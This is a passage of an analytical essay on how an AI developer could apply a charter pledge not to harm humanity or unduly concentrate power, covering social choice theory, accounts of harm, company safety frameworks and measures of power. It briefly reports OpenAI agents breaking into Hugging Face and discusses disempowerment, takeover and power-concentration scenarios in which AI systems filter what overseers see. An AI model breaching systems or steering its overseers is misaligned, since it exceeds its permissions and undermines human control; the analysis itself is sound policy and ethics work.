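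A defender of the pledge could say that prohibitions on actions avoid both Arrow's theorem and Sen's empty set, though they may leave everyone with an outcome they like less than some other one. A developer that never promised a good outcome can accept this without breaking its pledge. The defence is sound, but only once there is a list of prohibitions to apply.

### Choosing the list

In their 1992 paper, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura set aside how a society decides which strategies to permit. Suzumura returned to the question in 1996. He asks people to rank outcomes together with the system of rights that produces them, because they may care about both. For example, three children may care whether their father cuts a cake into equal pieces or lets them discuss how to divide it, even if they would end up with the same pieces. A rule then combines people's rankings into a social ranking,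 from which society picks the best system.

This is full aggregation, and it faces the difficulties Arrow described. It doesn't resolve Sen's conflict either. Suzumura constructs a case in which two people favour the same system of rights, then exercise those rights in a way that produces an outcome both like less than another.

A simpler method would give everyone a veto, letting the developer do only what nobody forbids. This needs no ranking, but it would permit almost nothing. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of forbidding an option, independently of everyone else. The probability that none of *n* people forbids it is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 people and 0.00004, or about one in 23,000, for 1,000 people. For an option to have an even chance of being permitted by everyone alive, each person's probability of forbidding it would have to be about one in twelve billion.

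In practice, people's objections aren't independent. If everyone forbade the same 1% of options, the other 99% would remain allowed however many people had a veto. But giving everyone a veto works only if people agree on what to allow as well as what to forbid, because one person who objects to all AI can block everything.

Majority voting protects the developer from that person, but it can also forbid everything. Suppose four people vote on the running example. One would permit only licensing the model to a single government, another only licensing it to ten firms, the third only releasing it to everyone, and the fourth only withholding it. Each view is coherent, but every option has three votes against it and one in favour, so the majority forbids all four and leaves the developer with no permitted option.

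A higher bar for prohibitions prevents every option from being forbidden. If each of *n* people accepts at least one of *m* options, there can be at most *n*(*m* − 1) objections, so the options cannot all have objections from more than a fraction (*m* − 1)/*m* of the people. With four options, a rule that forbids only what more than 75% of people oppose always leaves something permitted. With a hundred versions of the licence, the bar rises to 99%. Slightly more than 1% of humanity, or some 83 million people, could then block any prohibition, so one large country could prevent a ban on an abuse it favours.

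OpenAI avoided having to combine people's values by writing the Charter itself, with feedback from people inside and outside the company. This gives up Arrow's condition that no one person's ranking always prevails, with the company in place of the person. That may be acceptable for a promise about the company's own conduct, since people usually word their own promises, but it is less so when the promise is supposed to limit its author's power.

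### Interpreting the list

People still have to apply the list, and a company rarely leaves a decision this important to one person. Suppose three reviewers at our developer, Ana, Ben and Chloe, consider a proposed use of the model. They agree that the developer must refuse if the use harms humanity and the Charter forbids such uses outright, and that otherwise it may go ahead.

Ana thinks the clause is an outright ban and that this use harms humanity. Ben agrees about the harm but thinks the clause states only one of the purposes for which OpenAI will use its influence. Chloe agrees that the clause is an outright ban but thinks this use does humanity no harm.

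| | This use harms humanity | Such uses are forbidden | This use is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that the use harms humanity, that such uses are forbidden, and that this use is allowed. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a rule gives all people equal weight and treats all the questions in the same way, it can't turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments on connected questions like these into complete and consistent collective judgments.

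The developer can get the answer it wants by choosing what to ask the reviewers. It sells if it asks them only whether to go ahead, but refuses if it asks them separately about harm and about the Charter and draws the conclusion itself. A developer could prevent this by committing in advance to one method. Voting on the separate questions seems better for a public pledge because it leaves a record of reasons that outsiders can examine. They could see, for instance, that most reviewers thought the use was harmful.

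How often the dilemma arises depends partly on how the prohibition is worded. If it bans helping anyone make nerve gas, reviewers have little to disagree about, because they only need to decide whether the customer is making it. They have much more to disagree about if it bans actions that "harm humanity", including whether one group's gain can make up for another's loss.

### Choosing within the permitted set

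The negative reading leaves the developer free to choose among any options that remain after the reviewers finish, so the problem of combining people's values returns only if someone insists that the choice should reflect what people want. OpenAI's mission seems to include a requirement like that, but a reader who takes the pledge purely as a limit can consistently deny this.

Prohibitions can even make a collective choice easier. In the earlier example with three groups, majorities preferred the government to the firms, the firms to everyone, and everyone to the government. If we leave withholding aside, prohibiting one of these options ends the cycle by leaving only two, and majority voting works well between two options.

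But which prohibition it is decides the winner.

| The clause rules out | Options left | Winner, by two groups to one |
|---|---|---|
| The single government | Ten firms, everyone | Ten firms |
| The ten firms | Single government, everyone | Everyone |
| Release to everyone | Single government, ten firms | Single government |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Someone writing the list who wanted the ten firms to win would only have to describe the single government as an undue concentration of power, and could then hold a fair vote. So a prohibition can decide which option wins even though it doesn't rank the options. It therefore matters whether the list reflects what nearly everyone accepts or only the views of the people who wrote it.

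### Evidence of agreement about prohibitions

If almost everybody would forbid the same things, most of these difficulties become small. A requirement of 99% agreement would be easy to meet, and whoever writes the list would have little room to favour anyone. There is some evidence that people unite more easily against harms than behind benefits, but it is indirect.

The best-known count is a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, which predates the present generation of AI. They reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Sixty of the documents included non-maleficence, or doing no harm. Forty-one included beneficence, or doing good, but rarely defined it.

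This fits the idea that a prohibition is easier to agree on. But 24 of the 84 documents didn't mention non-maleficence, and no principle appeared in all of them. Transparency, which developers are supposed to provide, appeared in 73. Jobin and her colleagues also found that documents naming the same principle differed on what it meant, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. The count is also a poor guide to what humanity thinks, because richer countries produced most of the documents.

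In seven studies reported in 2009, Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, Sana Sheikh and Sebastian Hepp compared how people regard proscriptive morality, which concerns what people should not do, and prescriptive morality, which concerns what they should do. Participants saw prohibitions as mandatory and more concrete, and positive duties as more abstract and more a matter of choice. They blamed people more for breaking a prohibition than for failing to do good, and gave more credit for doing good than for refraining from wrong.

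These findings help explain why a company's critics would rather hold it to a pledge to "avoid" harm than to a pledge to "benefit" humanity, but they don't show that people agree about what to prohibit. Two people can regard their prohibitions as strict and concrete while one forbids blasphemy and the other censorship.

In a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. This should remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding.

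The experts each named the three risks that worried them most, and their answers showed "dispersion rather than consensus". The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, named by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power, named by 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts did lean towards these two dangers, which are the ones in the Charter's clause, but about three quarters of them left each one out of their top three.

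That result isn't conclusive evidence against prohibitions, because the study measured views about risks, not about what anyone should forbid. An expert who worries more about disinformation may still want a ban on AI-designed pathogens. The experts who rated these two risks gave them almost identical average severity scores on a five-point scale, 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.47 for centralised power. They put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21% for the first and 18% for the second if governments and companies carried on as usual. These figures are high enough to suggest that many of the experts would support some limit on both.

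The scale also shows how hard it is to compare harms without weighing them. It counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Taken literally, that equates one death with a loss of $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, but they needed a common scale to compare 24 risks.

### Agreement on wording and agreement on cases

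Public campaigns have gathered much broader support. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that must never be allowed. The call didn't include a list of these. Its organisers gave examples separately, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without control, so a signatory could support the call without accepting every example.

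*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has supporters who rarely endorse the same document, including the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Pause AI. Its stated purpose is "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". Hardly anyone opposes that, but it doesn't decide our example, because humans would be in charge whether AI was controlled by an elected government with an exclusive licence, ten firms or a dictator's secret police.

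Such broad support is evidence that people will agree on a prohibition's wording. To find out whether they also agree on what it forbids, researchers would have to give people from many countries the same detailed cases and ask whether each is forbidden, which neither campaign set out to do.

The ban on chemical weapons shows that states can agree on an unusually precise prohibition and still disagree about how to apply it. Nearly every state has joined the convention that bans these weapons, but it allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. States then argued for years about whether the convention permits police to use such chemicals as aerosols. In 2021 its members decided that it doesn't, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions.

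A developer could respond by forbidding only the cases that nearly everyone agrees should be forbidden. The list would probably include helping a terrorist group make a pathogen, and the developer could apply it with very little combining of values, since there is little disagreement to resolve when 99% of people agree. But the list would be short. It would leave out the exclusive licence to an elected government, the ten firms, and keeping the model in-house, because people disagree about all three. The clause on power would then forbid a coup but permit almost everything that might lead to one.

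If the developer wants the clause to cover more cases, it has to take a side in those disputes, and the most it can do for people who disagree is to tell them in advance which side it takes. It could publish its verdicts on a set of detailed cases, with reasons, before any customer asks. Not everyone would consent to the verdicts, but outsiders could object while the cases were still hypothetical and later check whether the developer had judged a paying customer by the same standard.

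## Fixing what counts as harm to humanity

The Charter doesn't define what makes a use harmful to humanity, so a developer that wants to publish verdicts on detailed cases has to decide that first. Almost every popular technology harms some people without harming everyone, so the verdict depends on how many people must be harmed, how badly, and whether other people's gains can make up for it.

### Four readings of one phrase

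On the any-person reading, a use of AI harms humanity if it harms at least one person. On the net reading, it does so only if the losses outweigh the gains across all people. The nearly-everyone reading requires almost all people to end up worse off. On the collective reading, the use must harm humanity as a whole, by causing human extinction or permanently ending people's ability to govern themselves.

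Suppose a use of the model gives 7.9 billion people 1 unit of welfare each and takes 10 units each from another 100 million. The gains total 7.9 billion units and the losses 1 billion, for a net gain of 6.9 billion. The any-person reading forbids this use because it harms 100 million people. The net reading permits it because the total is positive, and the nearly-everyone reading permits it because 98.75% of people gain. The collective reading also permits it because humanity survives and still governs itself.

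Two more cases separate the other three readings.

| Use of the model | Any person | Net | Nearly everyone | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 billion people gain 1 unit each, 100 million lose 10 each | Forbid | Permit (+6.9 billion) | Permit | Permit |
| 7.9 billion people lose 1 unit each, 100 million gain 100 each | Forbid | Permit (+2.1 billion) | Forbid | Permit |
| All 8 billion gain 5 units each, but people permanently lose the power to govern themselves | Permit | Permit (+40 billion) | Permit | Forbid |

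The 5 units in the last row already account for whatever each person loses by no longer having a say. Readers who think that no comfort could make up for that loss are relying on a theory of benefit.

Under the net reading, no loss to a minority is too great if enough other people gain. In the first case, the net reading would forbid the use only if each of the 100 million lost more than 79 units. If everyone else's gain doubled, that threshold would rise to 158 units. Nozick's argument about separate lives is an objection to this kind of trade.

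Applied literally, the any-person reading would stop a developer from selling almost anything, and OpenAI evidently doesn't read its promise this way. In explaining its rules for models, it gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and should not stress that the user must first justify the business ethically. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year. One business plan adds very little to that total, but on the any-person reading even that small addition would count as harm to humanity.

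The nearly-everyone and collective readings permit far too much. A use that helped a regime murder twenty million people would pass both, because most people would be no worse off and humanity would survive and go on governing itself. Yet international law calls murder on this scale a crime against humanity, a term that closely matches the Charter's phrase. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors have to prove a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, but not that most of the world suffered, and the defence can't offset the harm with benefits to everyone else. The philosopher David Luban argued in 2004 that "humanity" in this term means both the human race and the quality of being human, so an attack on one group can wrong humanity without threatening its survival.

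The legal term suggests a narrower version of the any-person reading, on which a use harms humanity if it does grave harm to a large number of people, whatever anyone else gains. This fits fairly well with the rest of the Charter, where OpenAI writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must look after other people's interests. The law generally requires a trustee to be impartial among the beneficiaries, so a trustee can't ruin one of them to make the others richer. OpenAI may have meant the word loosely, though, since courts are unlikely to enforce a fiduciary duty to eight billion people.

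### What harm presupposes

None of this explains what it means to harm someone, and philosophers disagree about that. The most common answer is the comparative account, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A developer can't apply this account without a theory of what makes people better off.

A definition of harm also needs a baseline. Suppose the model puts a translator out of work. She is worse off than she was last year, but if a rival was about to release a model that would have replaced her too, she may be no worse off than she would have been anyway. The comparative account measures harm against what would have happened anyway, so two developers could each point to the other and deny having harmed her.

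The comparative account also counts many failures to help as harms. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him. A developer that withholds a model which would have cured a disease is in Batman's position, though far more is at stake. The Charter's wording avoids the question of whether withholding the model is a harm, because OpenAI promises to avoid enabling harmful *uses*, and a model that stays switched off has no uses, even if people die as a result.

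The comparative account of harm is harder to apply to future people. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations these policies change who exists. Suppose widespread use of a model leaves people in 2200 with a damaged but bearable world. Most of them would never have been born without the model, so it's hard to say they would have been better off, and on the comparative account the model didn't harm them. Most people who read a pledge to humanity would be surprised if it offered nothing to future generations.

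Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) defines harm as a setback to a person's interests, the things in which they have a stake. Feinberg thought a setback could justify a criminal law only if it also wronged the person. A shop owner who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged them. On this account, a developer can sell a translation model without counting every displaced translator as a victim, provided it has a separate view of what people owe each other.

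Feinberg's account needs only a thin theory of benefit, at least for serious harms. He singled out what he called welfare interests, such as health, freedom from severe pain, a minimum income and some freedom from interference. People need these whatever else they want from life, so a developer can avoid damaging them without knowing whether the best life is one of friendship, prayer or scholarship. Harm is harder to judge when it affects someone's larger aims. If a religious community shrinks because its younger members prefer talking to chatbots, the elders have lost what they lived for, while the young may think they have gained.

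Seana Shiffrin offered a non-comparative account of harm in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She defines harm as putting someone in a bad condition, such as pain, injury or disability, that conflicts with what they would rationally will, regardless of how they would otherwise have fared. In her example, a rich man can't reach his neighbours on an island, so he drops gold bars on them from a plane, each worth $5 million. One bar breaks a man's arm. The man may be better off overall, but Shiffrin holds that the donor has harmed him and had no right to take that risk without his consent. By contrast, a rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to save them from drowning. She argues that preventing greater harm can justify harming someone, but providing what she calls a pure benefit, which only adds to the good things somebody has, cannot.

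This distinction could change the verdict in the example with 7.9 billion winners. If their 1 unit each consists of better entertainment, it is a pure benefit and doesn't justify the harm to the 100 million. If the model protects them from a disease, the developer can at least weigh that protection against the harm. Shiffrin was discussing harms and benefits to the same person, and harming one person for the sake of another is harder to justify. The units don't capture these differences because they measure only the size of each gain.

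Shiffrin's account needs no baseline, and it can protect people in 2200 who would otherwise not have existed. It needs some way of telling which conditions are bad, but not a full theory of what makes life good. A pledge to humanity can hardly leave death out of what it counts as harm, but critics object that Shiffrin's account has trouble including it, since someone who has died is no longer in any condition.

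Bradley thinks all such accounts fail. He argues that a good account of harm should, among other things, match our judgments about cases, stay neutral between theories of well-being, and explain why harm matters. He finds that no existing account meets all his criteria, and he recommends that moral philosophers stop using the concept. Someone who follows this advice when drafting a pledge could write directly about how much better or worse off people will be, which requires a theory of benefit. Alternatively, they could name particular things, such as killing and torture, without using the general word "harm".

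### Whether people can recognise evils first

A list of particular evils avoids the need for a theory of benefit only if people can recognise evils without first knowing what is good, as several philosophers have argued they can.

Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), proposed a "heuristics of fear" for dealing with powerful technology. He thought it much easier to perceive what is bad than what is good, because we can't help noticing the bad but often notice a good only when we might lose it. Someone who has never thought about privacy learns its value when they find a hidden camera. Jonas therefore advised people to imagine the worst that a technology could do and, when humanity's survival is at stake, to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones.

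Fear may help us discover what matters, but it's a poor test of whether something is harmful. People have feared vaccines and railways, and many failed to fear asbestos. The developer deciding whether to release its model can also imagine disasters either way. If it releases the model, someone may die from an engineered pathogen, and if it doesn't, someone may die from a disease the model would have cured. Jonas relied on more than fear. He wanted to preserve "genuine" human life as well as bare survival, and he spent much of his book arguing on metaphysical grounds that human existence is valuable.

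In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that people have an urgent duty to relieve suffering but no comparable duty to make a contented person happier. He later added that people can agree on the worst evils of their society because they can see them, whereas they know ideal societies only from dreams and prophets. The survey evidence supports this claim about agreement only indirectly.

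In 1958, R. N. Smart replied to Popper by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill everybody instantly and painlessly. If all that matters is reducing suffering, the ruler should use it, because the dead don't suffer. Popper was giving advice about public policy and would have been horrified by this conclusion, but the case shows that a pledge can't rest on suffering alone. It must also count death as a harm, and the usual explanation of why a painless death is bad is that it deprives people of a good life they would have had.

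Judith Shklar's essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) starts from a worst evil that everyone knows and would avoid, cruelty and the fear it causes, rather than from a highest good. She used "cruelty" mainly to mean the strong deliberately inflicting pain on the weak for some purpose. She thought governments, with their police and armies, were the most dangerous source of it.

On Shklar's view, a developer that supplies an interrogation system to a secret police force clearly does harm, and we can conclude this without defining a good life. Her view is much less useful for accidents, unemployment or a pathogen that escapes from a careless laboratory, because nobody in those cases is being cruel. Michael Walzer argued in *On Negative Politics* (1996) that fear also depends on attachment, since people who are afraid want to protect something, such as their families or their faith. That is true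 of many fears, but it seems less true of the fear of torture, because someone can know that being burned is terrible without being able to say what attachment it threatens.

Bernard Gert came closest to a list of harms that a developer could use. In *Morality* (1998) he named five basic evils: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He defined an evil as something that all rational people avoid for themselves unless they have an adequate reason not to. A patient who accepts a painful operation has such a reason, but Gert considered it irrational to want pain for no reason. He wrote rules against causing each evil, such as "do not kill" and "do not disable", and he regarded lessening harm as the point of morality.

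Gert defines evils by what rational people avoid, so he doesn't have to derive his list of evils from an account of the good life. But recognizing "loss of pleasure" requires knowing what pleasure is, and he defines goods in the same way, as things no rational person would give up without an adequate reason. His goods largely mirror his evils, with freedom on one list and loss of freedom on the other. Gert is better described as having a very short theory of benefit, which nearly everyone accepts, than as having none.

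### Ranking evils and deciding marginal cases

A short list of harms works well for judging a use of AI that only adds to the evils in the world. But a developer can't use the list alone to decide what to do about a medical system that would save more patients but leave more of the survivors disabled. Death and disability are both on Gert's list, and he accepted that rational people can rank them differently.

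Health researchers have had to rank harms. The Global Burden of Disease project measures illness in lost years of healthy life, so it gives each condition a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in its figures for 2004 to about 0.2 in its study for 2010, so ten years of blindness went from counting as about six lost years of life to about two. The weight fell because the researchers had changed the question, not because blindness had changed. For the 2010 study, they asked members of the public which of two people they thought was healthier, which changed both whom they asked and whether they were measuring health or something closer to welfare.

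Marginal cases raise the same difficulty. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that a physical disability is usually just a way of being different, and that much of what makes it a disadvantage is how other people respond. If she is right, Gert's list is wrong to include disability. Another case is a lonely man who talks to an AI companion for six hours a day, enjoys it, wants to continue, and no longer sees his friends. If a good life consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants, the companion has probably done him no harm. If friendship is good in itself, the companion has harmed him greatly, and his contentment makes the harm worse.

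Amartya Sen gave a partial answer in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He pointed out that people can compare the heights of Mount Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world, and can see that ending slavery was an improvement without a picture of a perfectly just society. This shows that we can rank evils with an incomplete theory, though not with no theory at all, since even comparing heights requires some idea of what height is.

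A developer could consult several theories of benefit and prohibit only what is harmful under all of them. Torture causes pain, frustrates what the victim wants and destroys goods such as health and trust, so it is harmful under any of the usual theories. The same is true of mass killing and enslavement. These evils may seem recognisable without any theory because they are harmful whichever theory one chooses. The AI companion is not harmful under all of these theories, so a purely negative pledge should probably leave it to the developer's other policies.

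### Overall harm, named wrongs and a number

Google's first attempt, in 2018, contained both a general test and some specific bans. After thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, the company published seven principles for AI and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue. The first kind was technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three kinds were weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

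The ban on overall harm is the net reading with a safety margin, although it looks like a limit. In the example of the 7.9 billion and the 100 million, the gains are nearly eight times the losses, which would count as substantial by most standards. Google also decided for itself whether the gains were large enough, since the test was what "we believe". Outsiders could check the other three items much more easily, particularly the ban on weapons.

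In February 2025 Google dropped its whole list of prohibitions, including the ban on weapons. Its new principles still commit it to developing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and still mention international law and human rights. This is some evidence that specific prohibitions restrict a company more than a promise to weigh benefits against risks, because a company has little reason to remove a rule that never constrains it.

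In the *Model Spec*'s red-line principles, OpenAI (2025) says that its models should never facilitate "critical and high severity harms", including genocide, torture, war crimes, human trafficking and forced labour, the creation of biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, terrorism, child abuse and persecution. A reader can identify these harms without working out whether the rest of the world benefits. Treaties define several of them, including genocide and torture, so a developer can use definitions that governments have already debated.

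The list has two weaknesses. First, it begins with "such as", so it leaves room for other harms of the same severity and brings back the question of how to measure severity. Second, the next principle forbids uses that undermine "human autonomy", a phrase that isn't based on any treaty. People can dispute whether the lonely man's companion undermines his autonomy as much as whether it harms him.

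A list of named wrongs also leaves open how much help with a wrong counts and how many victims there must be. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs its response to the most dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company calls this a deliberately high bar and says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

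The definition in version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the current one. In August 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite had begun. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework, announcing that the model Astra had reached the highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical". No new version seems to have been published by early December.

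On its face, the definition counts victims and damage without subtracting anybody's gains, so it can give a very different result from the net reading. Suppose that 1 unit is worth $200. The 7.9 billion people then gain $1.58 trillion in total, while the 100 million lose $2,000 each, or $200 billion in total. That is a surplus of $1.38 trillion on the net reading, but the $200 billion of damage is enough to count as severe harm under the definition.

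A $2,000 loss can ruin a poor family and hardly affect a rich one, but both losses add the same amount to a total measured in dollars. Using that total to measure harm assumes that equal sums benefit everyone equally, which most people wouldn't accept.

OpenAI tracks a capability that could cause harm on this scale only if the harm is also plausible, measurable, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the harm in the same way with the tools available in, for example, 2021. A fixed date is a sensible baseline because a developer can't use a rival's latest model to argue that a harm isn't new. OpenAI can still relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but it would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

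These tests leave out harms that spread thinly or slowly. For instance, the framework excludes persuasion because it doesn't fit the criteria, and OpenAI handles it through other policies. Making people easier to mislead is one of the few harms that could affect nearly everyone, but if a model did this slightly to billions of people, there might be no deaths to count and no date when the damage happened.

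OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a second definition with a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, though OpenAI says its methods for assessing this are at an early stage. When OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May 2026, it said the document shows how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

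The thresholds differ widely in how much financial damage they equate with one death. Fifty deaths or $1 billion works out at $20 million a death. Two thousand deaths or $200 billion, near the bottom of the *Preparedness Framework*'s range, works out at $100 million. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts implied $100,000, a thousandth of that. Nobody who wrote these thresholds meant to put a price on a life, but a definition that includes both deaths and dollars needs a number for each, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

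A single-incident rule creates another gap. If a model gave bad medical advice that killed 5,000 people one at a time, no single incident would come near 50 deaths.

### Harm to an abstraction

Named wrongs and casualty figures cover harm to people but don't define harm to humanity as a whole. Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) is largely about this difficulty. Asimov's robots must obey a law against injuring a human being, and two of them, Daneel and Giskard, come to think that a higher law must forbid injuring humanity. Giskard has doubts, because a robot can see an individual and judge whether that person is hurt, but humanity is too abstract to examine in this way. At the end of the book, he allows a plan that will slowly make the Earth radioactive because he expects it to drive people to settle the galaxy. He is destroyed by his uncertainty about whether this was right.

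If Giskard makes a mistake, it is treating harm to humanity as a net total that can come out positive even though the Earth becomes uninhabitable. His law also forbids letting humanity come to harm through inaction, so he can't decline to judge. The Charter's prohibition doesn't cover inaction, so a developer that can't tell whether a plan would be good for humanity in the long run can refuse to take part.

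Defining harm to humanity by a few specific outcomes can make the concept more manageable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that every human has died. Irreversible collapse means that people have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, even if some survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term direction, with no realistic way to regain it. This could happen while people remain alive and prosperous, as in the last row of the table.

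We can identify extinction without a theory of what benefits humanity, even if explaining why it is bad might require one. Collapse is harder to identify without such a theory. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as destroying or drastically curtailing humanity's "long-term potential", and readers who disagree about what humanity should become will disagree about what would curtail that potential. One person might see a world of contented farming villages as a ruin, while another might see it as a success.

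Disempowerment is easier to test for than it sounds. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count delegating decisions to AI as a loss of control in itself, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A developer can check for each of these. If a city lets a model run its water supply, for example, the developer can ask whether the council could switch to another system next year and whether anybody there still knows how the pumps work. Nobody can observe whether disempowerment is permanent, so the developer has to judge how likely it is that people could recover what they gave up.

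These outcomes are so rare that a clause limited to them would almost never apply. Combining them with the narrower version of the any-person reading gives a workable definition: a use harms humanity if it kills, maims, tortures or enslaves people in large numbers, whatever anyone else gains, or if it ends humanity or its ability to govern itself. A developer would have to say what number is large, and OpenAI's own documents already use "thousands". The developer would count victims without having to weigh their losses against other people's gains.

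Under this definition, whether the developer must refuse in the original example depends on what losing 10 units means. If it means losing one's sight, the developer must refuse, even if 7.9 billion people would benefit. If it means losing a job and finding a worse one, the clause doesn't apply. The 100 million people would still have a serious complaint, but something other than a promise not to harm humanity would have to address it.

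## Fixing when a concentration of power is undue

To apply the Charter's ban on enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", a reader has to know what power is, how to tell whether a use concentrates it, and how much concentration is too much. The clause also has to cover more than a permanent world dictatorship, or it would add nothing to the Charter. Such a dictatorship would end humanity's ability to govern itself, which already counts as harm to humanity.

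### What power is

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a more formal definition in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He measured power as the change in the probability that B does it. Suppose a parliament has a 30% chance of passing a law that an AI company wants, and an 80% chance once the company threatens to switch off the models that run the country's tax office. On that law, the threat gives the company power of 0.5 over parliament.

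Dahl's definition of power, like the comparative account of harm, needs a baseline. If parliament was 80% likely to pass the law with or without the company's threat, the company has no power over it by this measure, however frightening the threat. The measure also covers only one decision, so the same company might have great power over parliament's tax policy and none over its abortion law.

Both definitions are easiest to apply when people openly disagree. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew attention to the power to keep a question from coming up, and Steven Lukes later added the power to shape what people want. An AI assistant that a billion people ask about politics could give its owner both kinds of power. If users gradually come to share the owner's opinions, the owner has no resistance to overcome.

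Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt Weber's definition of power to mean the ability to secure outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" makes this very broad. A laboratory that cures malaria has secured an outcome it favours without gaining power over anybody. If the Charter's clause covered that kind of power, it would count against drug discovery, so it makes more sense to read "power" as power over other people.

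It also makes sense to count power that nobody has used yet, because a developer has to decide whether to grant a licence before the customer does anything with it. At that point, the developer can only judge what the customer will be able to do.

### Measuring how concentrated it is

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Three firms with 52%, 24% and 24% score 2,704 + 576 + 576 = 3,856. Three firms with 48%, 26% and 26% score 2,304 + 676 + 676 = 3,656, only about 5% lower.

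Suppose the three firms jointly run a body that decides by majority vote who may use a powerful model, and each firm's votes are proportional to its share. A firm with 52% would win every vote, so the other two could not change any decision. With 48%, it would need the support of one of them, and they could outvote it together.

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a voter's power by how often that voter turns a minority into a majority, across every order in which the voters could join a coalition. If three firms hold shares of 48, 26 and 26 percent, the second firm to join always creates the majority. Each firm comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the voting power.

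| Shares (%) | HHI | Voting power under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 52, 24, 24 | 3,856 | The leader has all of it |
| 48, 26, 26 | 3,656 | Each firm has a third |
| 52, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 3,280 | The leader has all of it |

The market in the last row has the lowest HHI in the table, yet one firm decides everything. A developer comparing these arrangements by HHI would rank the arrangement with equal voting power as more concentrated than this market.

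Economists use the index mainly to judge how hard firms have to compete for customers, so this isn't a fault in it. Measures of voting power can also miss control, because people can control a body without a majority of its votes. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, an American statute on companies that own banks, treats a company as controlling a bank once it has 25% of any class of voting shares. The Federal Reserve Board can also find control where a company has a smaller share but exercises "a controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

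*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an invented scenario that shows why such a rule is useful. In it, the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council. A company called Apex gets three seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Apex's systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read. Within a few years the council does what the company's executives want, without their ever needing to outvote the other members.

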